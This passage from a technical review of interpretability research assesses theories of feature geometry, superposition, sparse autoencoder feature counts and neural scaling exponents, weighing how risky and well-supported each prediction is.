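This comparison is mostly visual and involved some choices. For the states, the researchers picked two constants by eye and left out Gemma's strongest component, which tracked whether a state's name has two tokens. For the months, they found the main components without "May", whose word vector lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, "May" on its own stayed off the circle, but in the full prompt its activation moved into place over successive layers. A theory based on counts of word pairs cannot explain this effect of context.

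Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues used the theory to make a more specific prediction. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the representations should contain both the sphere and further components that resemble the two-cycle waves for months. The idea that the model stores a three-dimensional map does not by itself predict the further components.

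Five of the seven models had the extra components in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the cosine similarity with the predicted sphere was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For the next set of components, it was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects.

The evidence linking the sphere to the training text is weaker. In the Wikipedia sample, the association between two objects was unrelated to the angle between them. Storan and colleagues therefore searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which association and angle were related. Word vectors from those books had a similarity of 0.55 to the sphere, compared with 0.22 by chance. Because the books were selected for this relationship, the result shows that such text exists, but not that Mistral learned the sphere from it.

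### Altering the statistics

Months can still form a circle in a word embedding after the information about how often they appear together is removed. Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence entry between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. In a 1,000-dimensional embedding of 25,000 words, the circle survived with the months in the correct order, and the overlaps between their vectors came close to the deleted values.

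They attribute this to the many other words that also carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". When many words vary with the season like this, changing 144 of the table's 625 million entries barely affects its strongest eigenvectors.

The researchers tested this explanation by keeping only the months and ten seasonal words, with the entries between months still set to zero, and the circle returned. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months did not fall into order. So the circle depends on a seasonal pattern across the vocabulary and does not require the months to appear near one another. These experiments changed the counts used to build word vectors. Training a language model on altered text would be a stronger test.

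### Does superposition explain why related features are close?

Two years before these derivations, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that superposition doesn't explain this kind of arrangement. Suppose an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly and every latent has an accurate description. If superposition fully explained the activations, we could place the latents along any set of nearly perpendicular directions and lose nothing important. But then the days of the week would no longer lie in order around a circle, and latents with related meanings would no longer be close together. We could restore their positions by copying the SAE's decoder, but that wouldn't explain why the latents are arranged that way.

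The definition of superposition supports this argument, since a network could have overlapping, recoverable directions with the months in any order.

The toy model adds a training loss, which does favour some arrangements when features are correlated. Suppose the network again has one number for two on-off features, but now each occurs alone with probability a, and both occur together with probability b. If the features have opposite directions, the ReLU decoder fails only when both occur, for an expected loss of 2b. If they share a direction, with length 0.71, the decoder is correct when both occur but outputs half of each feature when only one does, for an expected loss of a. The shared direction is better when a is less than 2b. In their 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues likewise found that correlated features tended to lie at right angles when there was room and side by side when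 there was not.

Mendel considered a version of superposition in which correlations determine all the structure that matters, but was unsure whether a huge table of correlations would count as an explanation. The 2022 experiments did not settle this, because they only correlated features in small groups, which doesn't produce structures like the circle of calendar months.

Prieto and colleagues trained toy networks on word correlations from Wikipedia, and the months formed a circle when 10,000 words shared 1,000 dimensions. They also trained small networks on 12 artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, they put features in opposite pairs, and with 12, they placed all the features at right angles to each other. The arrangement therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as on the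 correlations.

Correlations and a training loss can explain the circle, though Mendel was right that superposition alone does not. The symmetry also addresses the doubt about large tables, since it reduces 66 values for the months to six. Mendel thought the next theory would more likely replace superposition than add to it. The word-vector theory partly supports this, because its basic directions are perpendicular patterns across the whole vocabulary, not sparse features.

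Most of the structure among SAE latents still has no such derivation. Some of it may come from curved shapes like the circle. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes individual latents as covering only part of a curve, which would explain why some related latents lie close together.

### What the theory risks

The theory does best on word vectors when judged by the four questions for judging a prediction. The directions can be derived from word counts and the training objective without measuring the vectors. Karkada and colleagues' formula for the relative sizes of the waves needs one fitted number, the rate at which association declines with distance, and they fit it to the text rather than to the vectors. The predicted sizes usually match the measured ones in relative but not absolute terms, because the simple version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues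 and the real M has many.

Engels and colleagues had already reported the circle in 2024, so it was not a new prediction, but other consequences of the theory were. For example, the theory implies that a linear probe can read the year from a word vector, with a squared error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components the probe uses. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The extra components for the night sky were also new, although applying the theory to a language model is an extrapolation.

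Calendar order is a specific prediction, because 12 months can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million ways, but any theory in which similar words get similar vectors would predict the same order. The sizes and spacing of the further waves are better evidence for this theory in particular.

Alternatively, networks may learn circles because circles are useful for calculation. Prieto and colleagues studied networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. These networks develop circles even though no two numbers appear together more than once, so we can't infer from a circle alone that co-occurrence caused it. For the months of the year, the evidence favours co-occurrence in the text as the cause. Word vectors form the circle without doing any arithmetic, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months without using rotation.

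Varying the width of the network could be another way to test the two accounts. Under the word-vector theory, the circle should remain however many dimensions the vectors have, while in Prieto and colleagues' networks it disappears as the networks get wider. Current language models can't be used for this test because they have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens. Researchers could instead train small models with a limited vocabulary at several widths.

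Researchers have not derived the theory for a full language model. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar account for a simplified form of next-token prediction, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. Even for word vectors, Storan and colleagues acknowledge that the hand calculation needs a symmetry many groups of words will not have. Without that symmetry, researchers can still calculate the eigenvectors numerically, but they cannot use the simple rule that predicts a circle or a sphere.

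## Predicting how many features a network has

Superposition is a claim about quantity, so the obvious risky prediction to make from it is a number of features. If a theory implied that a certain layer held between 1.0 and 1.2 million features, almost any other result would refute it. Nobody could guess such a number from common sense, whereas they could guess the order of the months around a circle.

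No theory yet predicts how many features a network has, and informal estimates differ widely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought it quite likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of a full list. In an online discussion, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant estimated 67 million features by guessing that the model was about 8,200 dimensions wide and squaring that number. Another guess in the same discussion, 12,000 dimensions, would more than double the estimate.

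Even if everyone agrees not to count mixtures such as "cat plus car", a layer may represent fewer features than it has room for, and the number of latents in an SAE trained on it may match neither number.

### How many features could fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how wide a layer must be to hold d features when at most k of them are active at once. The features' values lie between −1 and 1, and every reading must be within ε of the true value, whichever features are active.

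Suppose the directions are random and any two of them have a dot product smaller than ε/k. The k active features then add less than k × ε/k = ε of interference to any reading, so a linear decoder succeeds. The proof shows that m dimensions have room for at least

e^(mε²/4k²)

such directions. The number of features therefore grows exponentially with the width m, and the formula shows where the k² in the earlier comparison of decoders comes from. The paper also proves that no other choice of directions and linear decoder does much better. Adding a constant and a ReLU-like step to the decoder does not help much either.

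A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a width of only about C × k ln(d/k), where C is a constant the theorem does not specify. The table applies both formulas to a layer of 4,096 dimensions, with ε = 0.5 for the linear decoder and C = 2 for the sparse one.

| Features active at once | Features guaranteed, linear decoder | Features possible, sparse decoder |
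|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹¹ | 10⁸⁸⁹ |
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 10⁴⁴⁵ |
| 4 | 9 million | 10²²³ |
| 8 | 55 | 10¹¹² |
| 100 | 1 | 78 billion |

These figures are too unstable to serve as predictions. If C were 4 instead of 2, the last entry would fall from 78 billion to 2.8 million. The layer could hold 4,096 features at right angles with no interference, so the guarantee of 55 features is not a ceiling. The guarantee is low because it covers the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading the same way. Interference usually cancels out in part. With the typical overlap of 1/64 between random directions, 100 active features disturb a reading by about √100/64, or 0.16. This typical error does not depend on the total number of features in the layer.

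The predicted number of features depends as much on how error is measured as on the decoder. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that, for independent features, the R² scores of any linear decoder add up to at most the number of dimensions. If a feature counts only when its R² is at least 0.8, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096/0.8 = 5,120 linearly readable features. This is consistent with the much larger numbers in the table, because R² compares the error with the feature's own variance. A feature that is active on one input in a million has a variance of about 0.000001, so an error of 0.01 on ordinary inputs is enough to push its R² far below 0.8. The same error is harmless if the next layer depends only on whether the feature is on or off.

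Shi and colleagues also point out that width alone sets no limit on the number of features if a layer's numbers can be infinitely precise. If each of the 4,096 numbers can instead take only 256 distinguishable values, the layer can carry 32,768 bits, enough to specify any 100 active features from a list of about 10¹⁰⁰. This limit excludes almost nothing, because 5,000 features and 5 billion features are both far below it. Nobody expected a measured count to exceed it, so a count below it is no evidence for superposition.

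### Storing features and computing them

A network has to compute features as well as store them, and computing them limits their number far more. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that receive a list of on-off features and must compute the logical AND of many chosen pairs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. They proved that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of these output features.

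The proof is a counting argument. A network can be set up to compute any chosen list of ANDs only if its weights hold enough information to specify the list. With 10,000 input features there are about 50 million pairs, so specifying one pair takes nearly 26 bits. A layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others has 16.8 million weights, so at 8 bits per weight it can specify about 5 million ANDs. An earlier construction exceeds Adler and Shavit's limit, but it gives every input its own dimension.

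Some SAEs already have tens of millions of latents, more than this ceiling of a few million, although they are for wider layers. But the theorem limits how many ANDs one design can compute when researchers can choose any list of pairs. A trained network may need fewer bits per feature if its features follow a regular pattern. Applying the limit also requires knowing which features a layer computes and which it only passes on.

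Researchers have also constructed networks that compute many features. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a construction by Hänni and colleagues reaches about m^1.5 features in a network of width m, and Adler and Shavit come close to m² by applying a threshold after each stage. At a width of 4,096, these formulas give about 262,000 and 16.8 million features. But the second formula omits a logarithm, and including it reduces the 16.8 million to roughly 100,000. At realistic widths, omitted terms can therefore matter more than the exponents.

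### Lists that keep growing

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and counting only the latents that fire doesn't show how many features the network has. Many of the 34 million latents in an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet never fired. Silent latents may mean that the SAE has more latents than the network needs, but badly trained SAEs have them too.

Broad latents in a smaller SAE often split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. If the network had a definite list of features, one might expect the larger SAE to keep the smaller one's latents and add new ones instead. Templeton and colleagues found a general San Francisco latent in a smaller SAE and separate latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio in a larger one. Sometimes a broad latent remains but stops firing on inputs that a narrower latent covers. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may not fire on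 "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any size of SAE gives a complete list of indivisible features. The first test moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so its list had been incomplete. Others could replace latents that the smaller SAE already had. The second test trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents. Many of those latents turned out to be combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so they were not indivisible. Leask concluded that researchers should either look for the basic units another way or choose whatever SAE size suits the task.

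Leask's result is evidence against the idea that any particular SAE gives the true list of features. It is weaker evidence that no true list exists. An SAE may learn compounds because they help it reconstruct activations with few active latents, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes.

### The same data, a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as a match if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of latents with a match was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for SAEs with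 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

The overlap fell as the SAEs got larger and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise latent activity overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not provide a universal list of the features the model uses.

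One could try to estimate the total from the overlap, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many fish in the next catch are marked. If two lists of 32,768 latents share 42%, the same reasoning gives 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features.

This estimate assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, but Paulo and Belrose's data show that some are much easier to find again than others. If the assumption were true, a latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from each new SAE, and only about 1% of latents (0.58⁸) would be absent from all eight others. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

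Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model was different and the definition of a match was looser. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable ones fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

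Although the unstable latents changed individually from seed to seed, together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space each time. Different sets of directions can span the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this result with artificial data built from known features confined to a few dimensions. The SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual features. A network could therefore have a definite number of features even if SAEs trained on it learn different latents, but for features like these, counting latents will not reveal that number.

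### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg followed *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which proposes a theory in which the number of features has a definite meaning. The theory starts from a single postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is exactly a weighted sum, h = Wf, of a fixed set of d directions. The weights are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out, which ensures that an activation determines its features uniquely.

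Their first theorem is that these features are the only efficient way to describe the activations. Suppose a layer has a million features, of which at most 50 are active at once. Any other list of a million directions that reproduces every activation exactly, using at most 50 at a time, must be the same list in a different order. No list of any size can reproduce every activation using at most 49 at a time. A list of 999,999 directions would need at least 100 of them on some inputs. This gives "the number of features" a precise meaning and excludes mixtures like "cat plus car", because they are not needed to reproduce the activations.

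The theorem assumes that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with enough variation in their values. With a million features and K = 50, there are about 10²³⁵ such sets, so no collection of text could fully satisfy this assumption. Related features also violate it, since no text mentions jazz without mentioning music. The theorem therefore shows what would follow from the postulate in an ideal case, not that a real network has atomic features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's strong conclusion might be a reason to doubt the postulate.

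Real SAEs have far fewer latents than a network may have features, and they do not reconstruct activations perfectly. The second theorem, which the researchers call the recovery principle, covers this case. Number the features from the most common to the least common, and let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. For an SAE with n latents, let

T(n) = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … + p_d,

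the total frequency of all the features that would not fit on its list. The SAE recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C × T(n),

where C is a constant that does not depend on n or d. For example, if the features beyond the list have a total frequency of 0.001 and C is 10, the SAE must recover every feature that is active on at least 1% of inputs.

An SAE could represent only the n most common features, with error roughly proportional to T(n), so any SAE close to the best possible error must do about as well. It therefore needs a latent for every feature much more common than T(n), because without one it would reconstruct too many inputs badly. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone with a limited vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for both saves space, but describing a tree on its own takes an extra word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree"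 and "sidewalk" are more useful once the two sometimes appear apart.

The theorem therefore also assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart, and that the SAE may use exactly K latents per input. A third theorem extends the result to families in which a narrow feature always occurs with a broad one. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

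They derive three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data have many latents in common, namely those for features that are common in both.
3. Large enough SAEs recover both broad features and the narrower ones within them. If a broad latent disappears through splitting, it should therefore return in a still larger SAE.

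### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces 3,072 numbers per text, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces 4,096. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

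To test the first prediction, the researchers looked for latents with a match in every larger SAE. For Gemini, they also trained a second SAE at each of three sizes, using a different seed.

| Latents in the SAE | Match in a second SAE of the same size (Gemini) | Match in all larger SAEs (Gemini) | Match in all larger SAEs (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
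| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents thus had matches in all five larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues emphasise this figure, which is the highest for the three sizes in the table. Still, chance cannot explain these matches, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity near 0.7. Most latents evidently do not split in larger SAEs.

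Paulo and Belrose's results could also be consistent with a definite list of features, if larger SAEs recover more of it. In the table, as the SAEs grew from 512 to 32,768 latents, the share of latents with a match in a second SAE fell from 92% to 54%, but the number with a match rose from 470 to 17,856.

For the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets without it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the SAE for another collection. With principal component analysis (PCA), the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Some pairs of collections shared texts, which would make agreement easier, but this was also true for PCA, which still produced far fewer matches.

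The theory also predicts that the common latents should be the ones that match. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen latent with matches in all larger SAEs was more common than a randomly chosen one without them 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs. Across different collections of text, the figure was 84% to 93%. This prediction is more specific than predicting that many latents will match, but Paulo and Belrose had already found that the latents that fire most often tend to reappear with a new seed.

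To test the third prediction, the researchers chose categories with a known hierarchy: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They measured how well the single best latent identified each category. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents identified both broad and narrow categories best.

They also found the predicted disappearance and return. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to most words beginning with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" responded to every word beginning with "ah" but only 24% of those beginning with "ab", which now had their own latent. With 131,072 latents, the "a" latent responded to 95% of the "ab" words, and the "ab" latent was still present.

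Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents the SAE has. Suppose pets are either dogs or cats. With one latent, an SAE learns "pet". With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent responds to all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat".

However, the researchers had also varied the number of active latents per input, allowing 32 in the SAEs with up to 4,096 latents and 128 in the two largest sizes. When they allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The finding that large SAEs contain both broad and narrow latents still stands, but the most surprising part of the prediction, that a lost feature returns because the SAE has more latents, loses its support.

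The theorems require the SAE to use the right number of latents per input, K, but nobody knows K for a real model. A defender of the theory can therefore blame low persistence or a missing broad feature on the choice of sparsity rather than on the theory. Sparsity did affect persistence in the same experiment, where allowing 128 active latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents reduced it from 72.6% to 58.7%.

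### How much the theory risked

The theory compares well with most claims about features. Its predictions follow from a stated postulate that Peng and colleagues did not build from the results of these tests. They concede that the predictions were consistent with existing findings, but the predictions went against the widespread view that latents are unstable and become ever narrower. If hardly any latents had persisted, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

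It is hard to say how serious the trouble is, because the prediction was that "many" latents would persist, without giving a number. The recovery principle does imply a minimum. Suppose the frequencies of features fall as 1/rank², so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. T(n) is then roughly proportional to 1/n, and the theorem guarantees recovery of about the √(n/C) most common features. The value of C is unknown, but for 4,096 latents this gives 64 features if C is 1 and about 6 if C is 100.

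About 2,900 latents persisted in the experiments, roughly 45 times the larger of these minimums. The theorem would have been equally consistent with 100 or 4,000. A prediction that allows any number from 64 to 4,096, out of a possible range of 0 to 4,096, scores 0.016 on Meehl's index even if it succeeds.

The guarantee also depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. If they fell as 1/rank, as word frequencies roughly do, and the network had a million features, then for any C of 1 or more the theorem would not guarantee that an SAE with 4,096 latents recovers even one feature. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs trained on simulated data recover far more features than the theorem guarantees, and they say the bound is not tight. The theory is therefore compatible with the high persistence in real models, but does not yet explain why it is about 70%.

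PCA is a weak rival explanation because its directions depend on variances, which change with the data. A stronger test would use artificial vectors that have the same clusters and correlations as the real embeddings but no atomic features. If SAEs trained on those vectors also kept 70% of their latents as they grew, persistence would be weak evidence for atoms. Similar controls, such as the random-weight networks discussed earlier, have changed the interpretation of other SAE results.

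Gerasimov and colleagues' work suggests a test to distinguish two explanations of instability. If a latent is unstable because its feature is too rare for the SAE's list, a long enough list should make it stable, but a longer list should not help if the cause is that many sets of axes describe the same region equally well. Researchers could follow the unstable regions through SAEs of increasing size, training several SAEs with different seeds at each size and keeping the number of active latents fixed.

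A sharper version of the theory would predict how many features an SAE recovers, not only a minimum. The minimum is a poor guide to that number. When frequencies fall as 1/rank², the minimum grows by a factor of √8, or 2.8, each time the list becomes eight times longer, but in the Gemini experiments the number of latents that matched across seeds grew by a factor of 7.6 and then 5.0. A theory that derived such factors from the frequencies of features could be proved wrong by results at the next size. Researchers would need to set the number of active latents by a rule that doesn't refer to persistence, such as choosing the value at which latents' directions overlap least. They could then predict the number of persistent latents in an untested model. Peng and colleagues suggest trying the internal activations of language models next.

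The sharper version would also have to specify d, the total number of features, which Peng and colleagues describe only as unknown and probably very large. If the predicted d for a layer were 500,000, an SAE with 500,000 latents and the right sparsity should reconstruct activations almost perfectly, apart from training error. SAEs trained with different seeds should find nearly all the same features, and doubling the number of latents should add only duplicates and latents that never fire. If the larger SAE instead kept finding new latents that improved its reconstructions and reappeared across seeds, the prediction would be wrong.

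## Predicting how fast loss falls as models grow

As language models grow, their errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the overlaps between feature directions to calculate how steep this curve should be. If they are right, doubling a model's width should halve the part of its error that depends on width. No one can yet use superposition to calculate how many features a network has.

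### Loss, exponents and coefficients

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If it gets 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. The average over a test text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. This average can't reach zero, because many words could follow a phrase like "I really like".

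In many families of models, loss falls with the width m roughly as

L = C/m^s + L₀.

L₀ is the loss that remains no matter how wide the model is. The scaling exponent s sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as width grows, and the coefficient C sets how large it is at a given width. Doubling the width halves the first term if s is 1 but lowers it by 7% if s is 0.1, whatever the value of C.

Nobody can measure L₀ on its own, so an estimate of s depends on the estimate of L₀. Suppose models of width 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. If L₀ is 2, the losses exceed it by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and s is exactly 1. If L₀ is 1.5, the losses exceed it by 1.5, 1 and 0.75, and s averages 0.5. The second set of differences does not follow a power law exactly, so precise measurements over a wide range of widths can rule it out, but noisy measurements over a narrow range cannot.

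### From overlapping directions to an exponent

Liu and colleagues adapted the 2022 toy network, which compresses a list of features into m numbers and rebuilds the list with a ReLU. In their version, the i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^a, so a larger a means a steeper drop from common features to rare ones. The largest experiments used 10,240 features and values of m from 8 to 1,024.

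The researchers also used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, the network represented only the most common features, each in its own direction. With a reversed version, which pushes each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented every feature.

Without superposition, a network of width m ideally stores the m most common features perfectly and drops the others. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features,

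1/(m+1)^a + 1/(m+2)^a + … ≈ m^(1−a)/(a − 1),

if a is greater than 1 and the list of features is long. The scaling exponent is therefore a − 1, and it comes entirely from the data.

With strong superposition, the network drops nothing, and the loss comes from interference:

1. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlaps total at least d(d − m)/m, as noted earlier. Dividing by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives an average of at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). Mathematicians call this limit the Welch bound. If d is much larger than m, it is close to 1/m.
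2. When only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the error in the reading of any other feature equals the overlap between their directions. The average squared error is therefore about 1/m.
3. A negative constant and a ReLU can remove interference of size 1/√m. But the constant has to be about that large itself, and it lowers the correct reading by a similar amount, which again adds a squared error of about 1/m.
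4. If the number of features stays the same, the total loss is proportional to 1/m, so the scaling exponent is 1.

For 50,000 vectors, roughly the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, the bound gives these values:

| Width | Smallest possible average squared overlap | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| 2,000 | 0.00048 | 0.022 |
| 4,000 | 0.00023 | 0.015 |

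This argument does not depend on how often each feature occurs, so the exponent should stay near 1 for many kinds of data. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they fell as a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. The loss rose in proportion to the number of features active at once, but the exponent did not change.

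The argument fails when frequencies drop very steeply. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have the same small overlap with one another. The trained networks gave roughly that many features well-separated directions and squeezed the rarer ones together. If errors on the rarer features dominate, the loss follows the total frequency of everything beyond rank m²/2, which gives an exponent of 2(a − 1). In the experiments, the exponent was approximately the larger of the two values:

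s = max{1, 2(a − 1)}.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is an observation. Simply adding the two sources of error would suggest the opposite, because the slower-falling term eventually dominates a sum. They suggest that training reduces errors on common features first when frequencies are very unequal, but they have not solved the model and can't predict where the exponent changes. The derivation is therefore firmest where a is small, which is also the range that matters for language.

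### Why token frequencies matter

An exponent of 1 would not be enough to establish superposition, as the two formulas show.

| a | Exponent without superposition | Exponent with strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

A network without superposition would also have an exponent of 1 if a were 2, so telling the two cases apart requires measuring a independently of the loss. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and counted a million of them for each combination of four tokenizers and four collections of text. In every case a was close to 1, consistent with Zipf's law, the finding that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

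At a = 1, the two accounts predict exponents of 0 and 1. The actual gap is a little smaller, because the formula a − 1, which gives the 0, assumes an unlimited list of features. With 50,000 tokens, widening a network without superposition from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces the total frequency of the dropped tokens from 34% to 28%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.28. A measured exponent near 1 would still be very hard to explain if networks simply kept the most common tokens and dropped the rest.

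### Measurements on language models

Liu and colleagues evaluated four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted all the losses with a single shared exponent and coefficient, plus a separate floor for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

A second estimate comes from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The number of parameters in these models grows as m^2.52, where m is the width, and a reanalysis by other researchers found that loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.35. Multiplying the two exponents gives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for width.

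The predicted exponent of 1 lies more than two standard errors from the estimate of 0.91, so a strict test would reject it. The practical difference is modest, however. Making a model eight times wider would divide the width-dependent loss by 8 if the exponent were 1, and by 6.6 if it is 0.91. The derivation is also approximate, and the exponent missed 1 by a similar amount in the toy network whose frequencies fell in a straight line.

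Meehl's index accounts for both how far a prediction misses and how precise it is. The toy networks' exponents ranged from about 0 to 2, so we can take 2 as the width of the plausible range. The table scores a narrow and a wide version of each account against the measured value of 0.91.

| Account | Exponents it allows | Distance from 0.91 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, narrow | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
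| Superposition, wide | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No superposition, narrow | 0 to 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| No superposition, wide | 0 to 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The narrow version of the superposition account scores highest even though its prediction misses. Both superposition versions score higher than both alternatives, so the choice of tolerance does not change which account does better. It does affect whether the prediction counts as a success, and Liu and colleagues described both estimates as close to 1 without setting a tolerance in advance.

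The scores also assume that any exponent from 0 to 2 was plausible beforehand. But the open models were already available and the Chinchilla results had been public for three years, so anyone could have multiplied 2.52 by 0.35. The prediction is still some evidence because the value of 1 comes from geometry, with no number the researchers could adjust to match those results. They could, however, choose which toy network to study and which part of a language model to compare with it.

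### What connects the geometry to the loss

Predicting a language model's loss from the Welch bound requires several further assumptions. The first is that tokens are the features. A language model also represents grammar, topics and facts about the text so far, and nobody knows how common these are. A layer 1,000 wide has roughly 500,000 well-separated directions, enough for 50,000 tokens. If the model had ten million features, most would not fit, and the derivation of 1/m would no longer apply directly.

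Treating tokens as features also makes superposition easy to find. Liu and colleagues examined only the output layer, which holds one vector for each token. They concluded that the models were in strong superposition because every token's vector had a length well above zero and there were far more tokens than dimensions. Almost any working language model would pass that test. They also found that the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, but an untrained output layer would show the same pattern, because random vectors have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m. These checks show that the derivation's starting conditions hold for tokens, but they add little support for its conclusion about loss.

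The toy network used squared error, so Liu and colleagues need a further step to relate overlaps to cross-entropy. They consider an ideal case in which the model's last activation points exactly along the correct token's vector. Every other token then gets a score that depends on its overlap with the correct one. When they expand the logarithm in the loss, the terms proportional to the overlaps add up to a quantity that depends on the language, not on the width. The first terms that depend on width are the squared overlaps, which again scale as 1/m. This case leaves out any error the model makes in working out the next token.

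That omission matters because wider models are usually also deeper. Extra layers can improve the model's reasoning about the text, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to width. Liu and colleagues argue that designers roughly balance width and depth, so that both sources of loss shrink at a similar rate. If so, we would expect to measure an exponent near 1, but the measurement can't show that superposition caused it. Training a series of models with the same depth and different widths would remove this problem.

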